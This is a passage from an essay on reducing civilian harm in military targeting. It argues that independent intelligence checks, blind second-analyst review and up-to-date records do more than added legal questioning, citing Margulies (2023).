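Stronger intelligence checks would address more of the problem than more questioning by lawyers. Margulies (2023), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, names four barriers to reducing civilian harm: access to technology, flaws in thinking, poor procedures, and inadequate training and institutions. He argues that these barriers need systemic remedies and that the legal duty of constant care covers such efforts. A lawyer's question about one target may correct a flaw in someone's thinking, but it cannot link two databases or produce a new satellite image.

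Having analysts check their own work is not enough either, because they may repeat the assumption that caused the mistake. A second analyst could receive the images without the label and say what the building appears to be. For software-generated targets, analysts could record their own view before they see the score, as the cadets did. Both checks are fairly easy for buildings but harder for people, whose role in an armed group may appear only in records the software has already used.

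If a force can adopt only some of these reforms, it should probably start with better records and independent intelligence checks. The lawyer can then ask whether somebody outside the original team has checked the identification, how old the evidence is and what would change the analyst's mind. If nobody outside the team has checked it and there is time to do so, the lawyer can decline to clear the strike unconditionally and tell the commander why. The lawyer needs persistence to do this, but doesn't need to know how to read images. When a launcher is about to fire, there may be time only to compare its coordinates with the no-strike list, which won't help unless the list is up to date.
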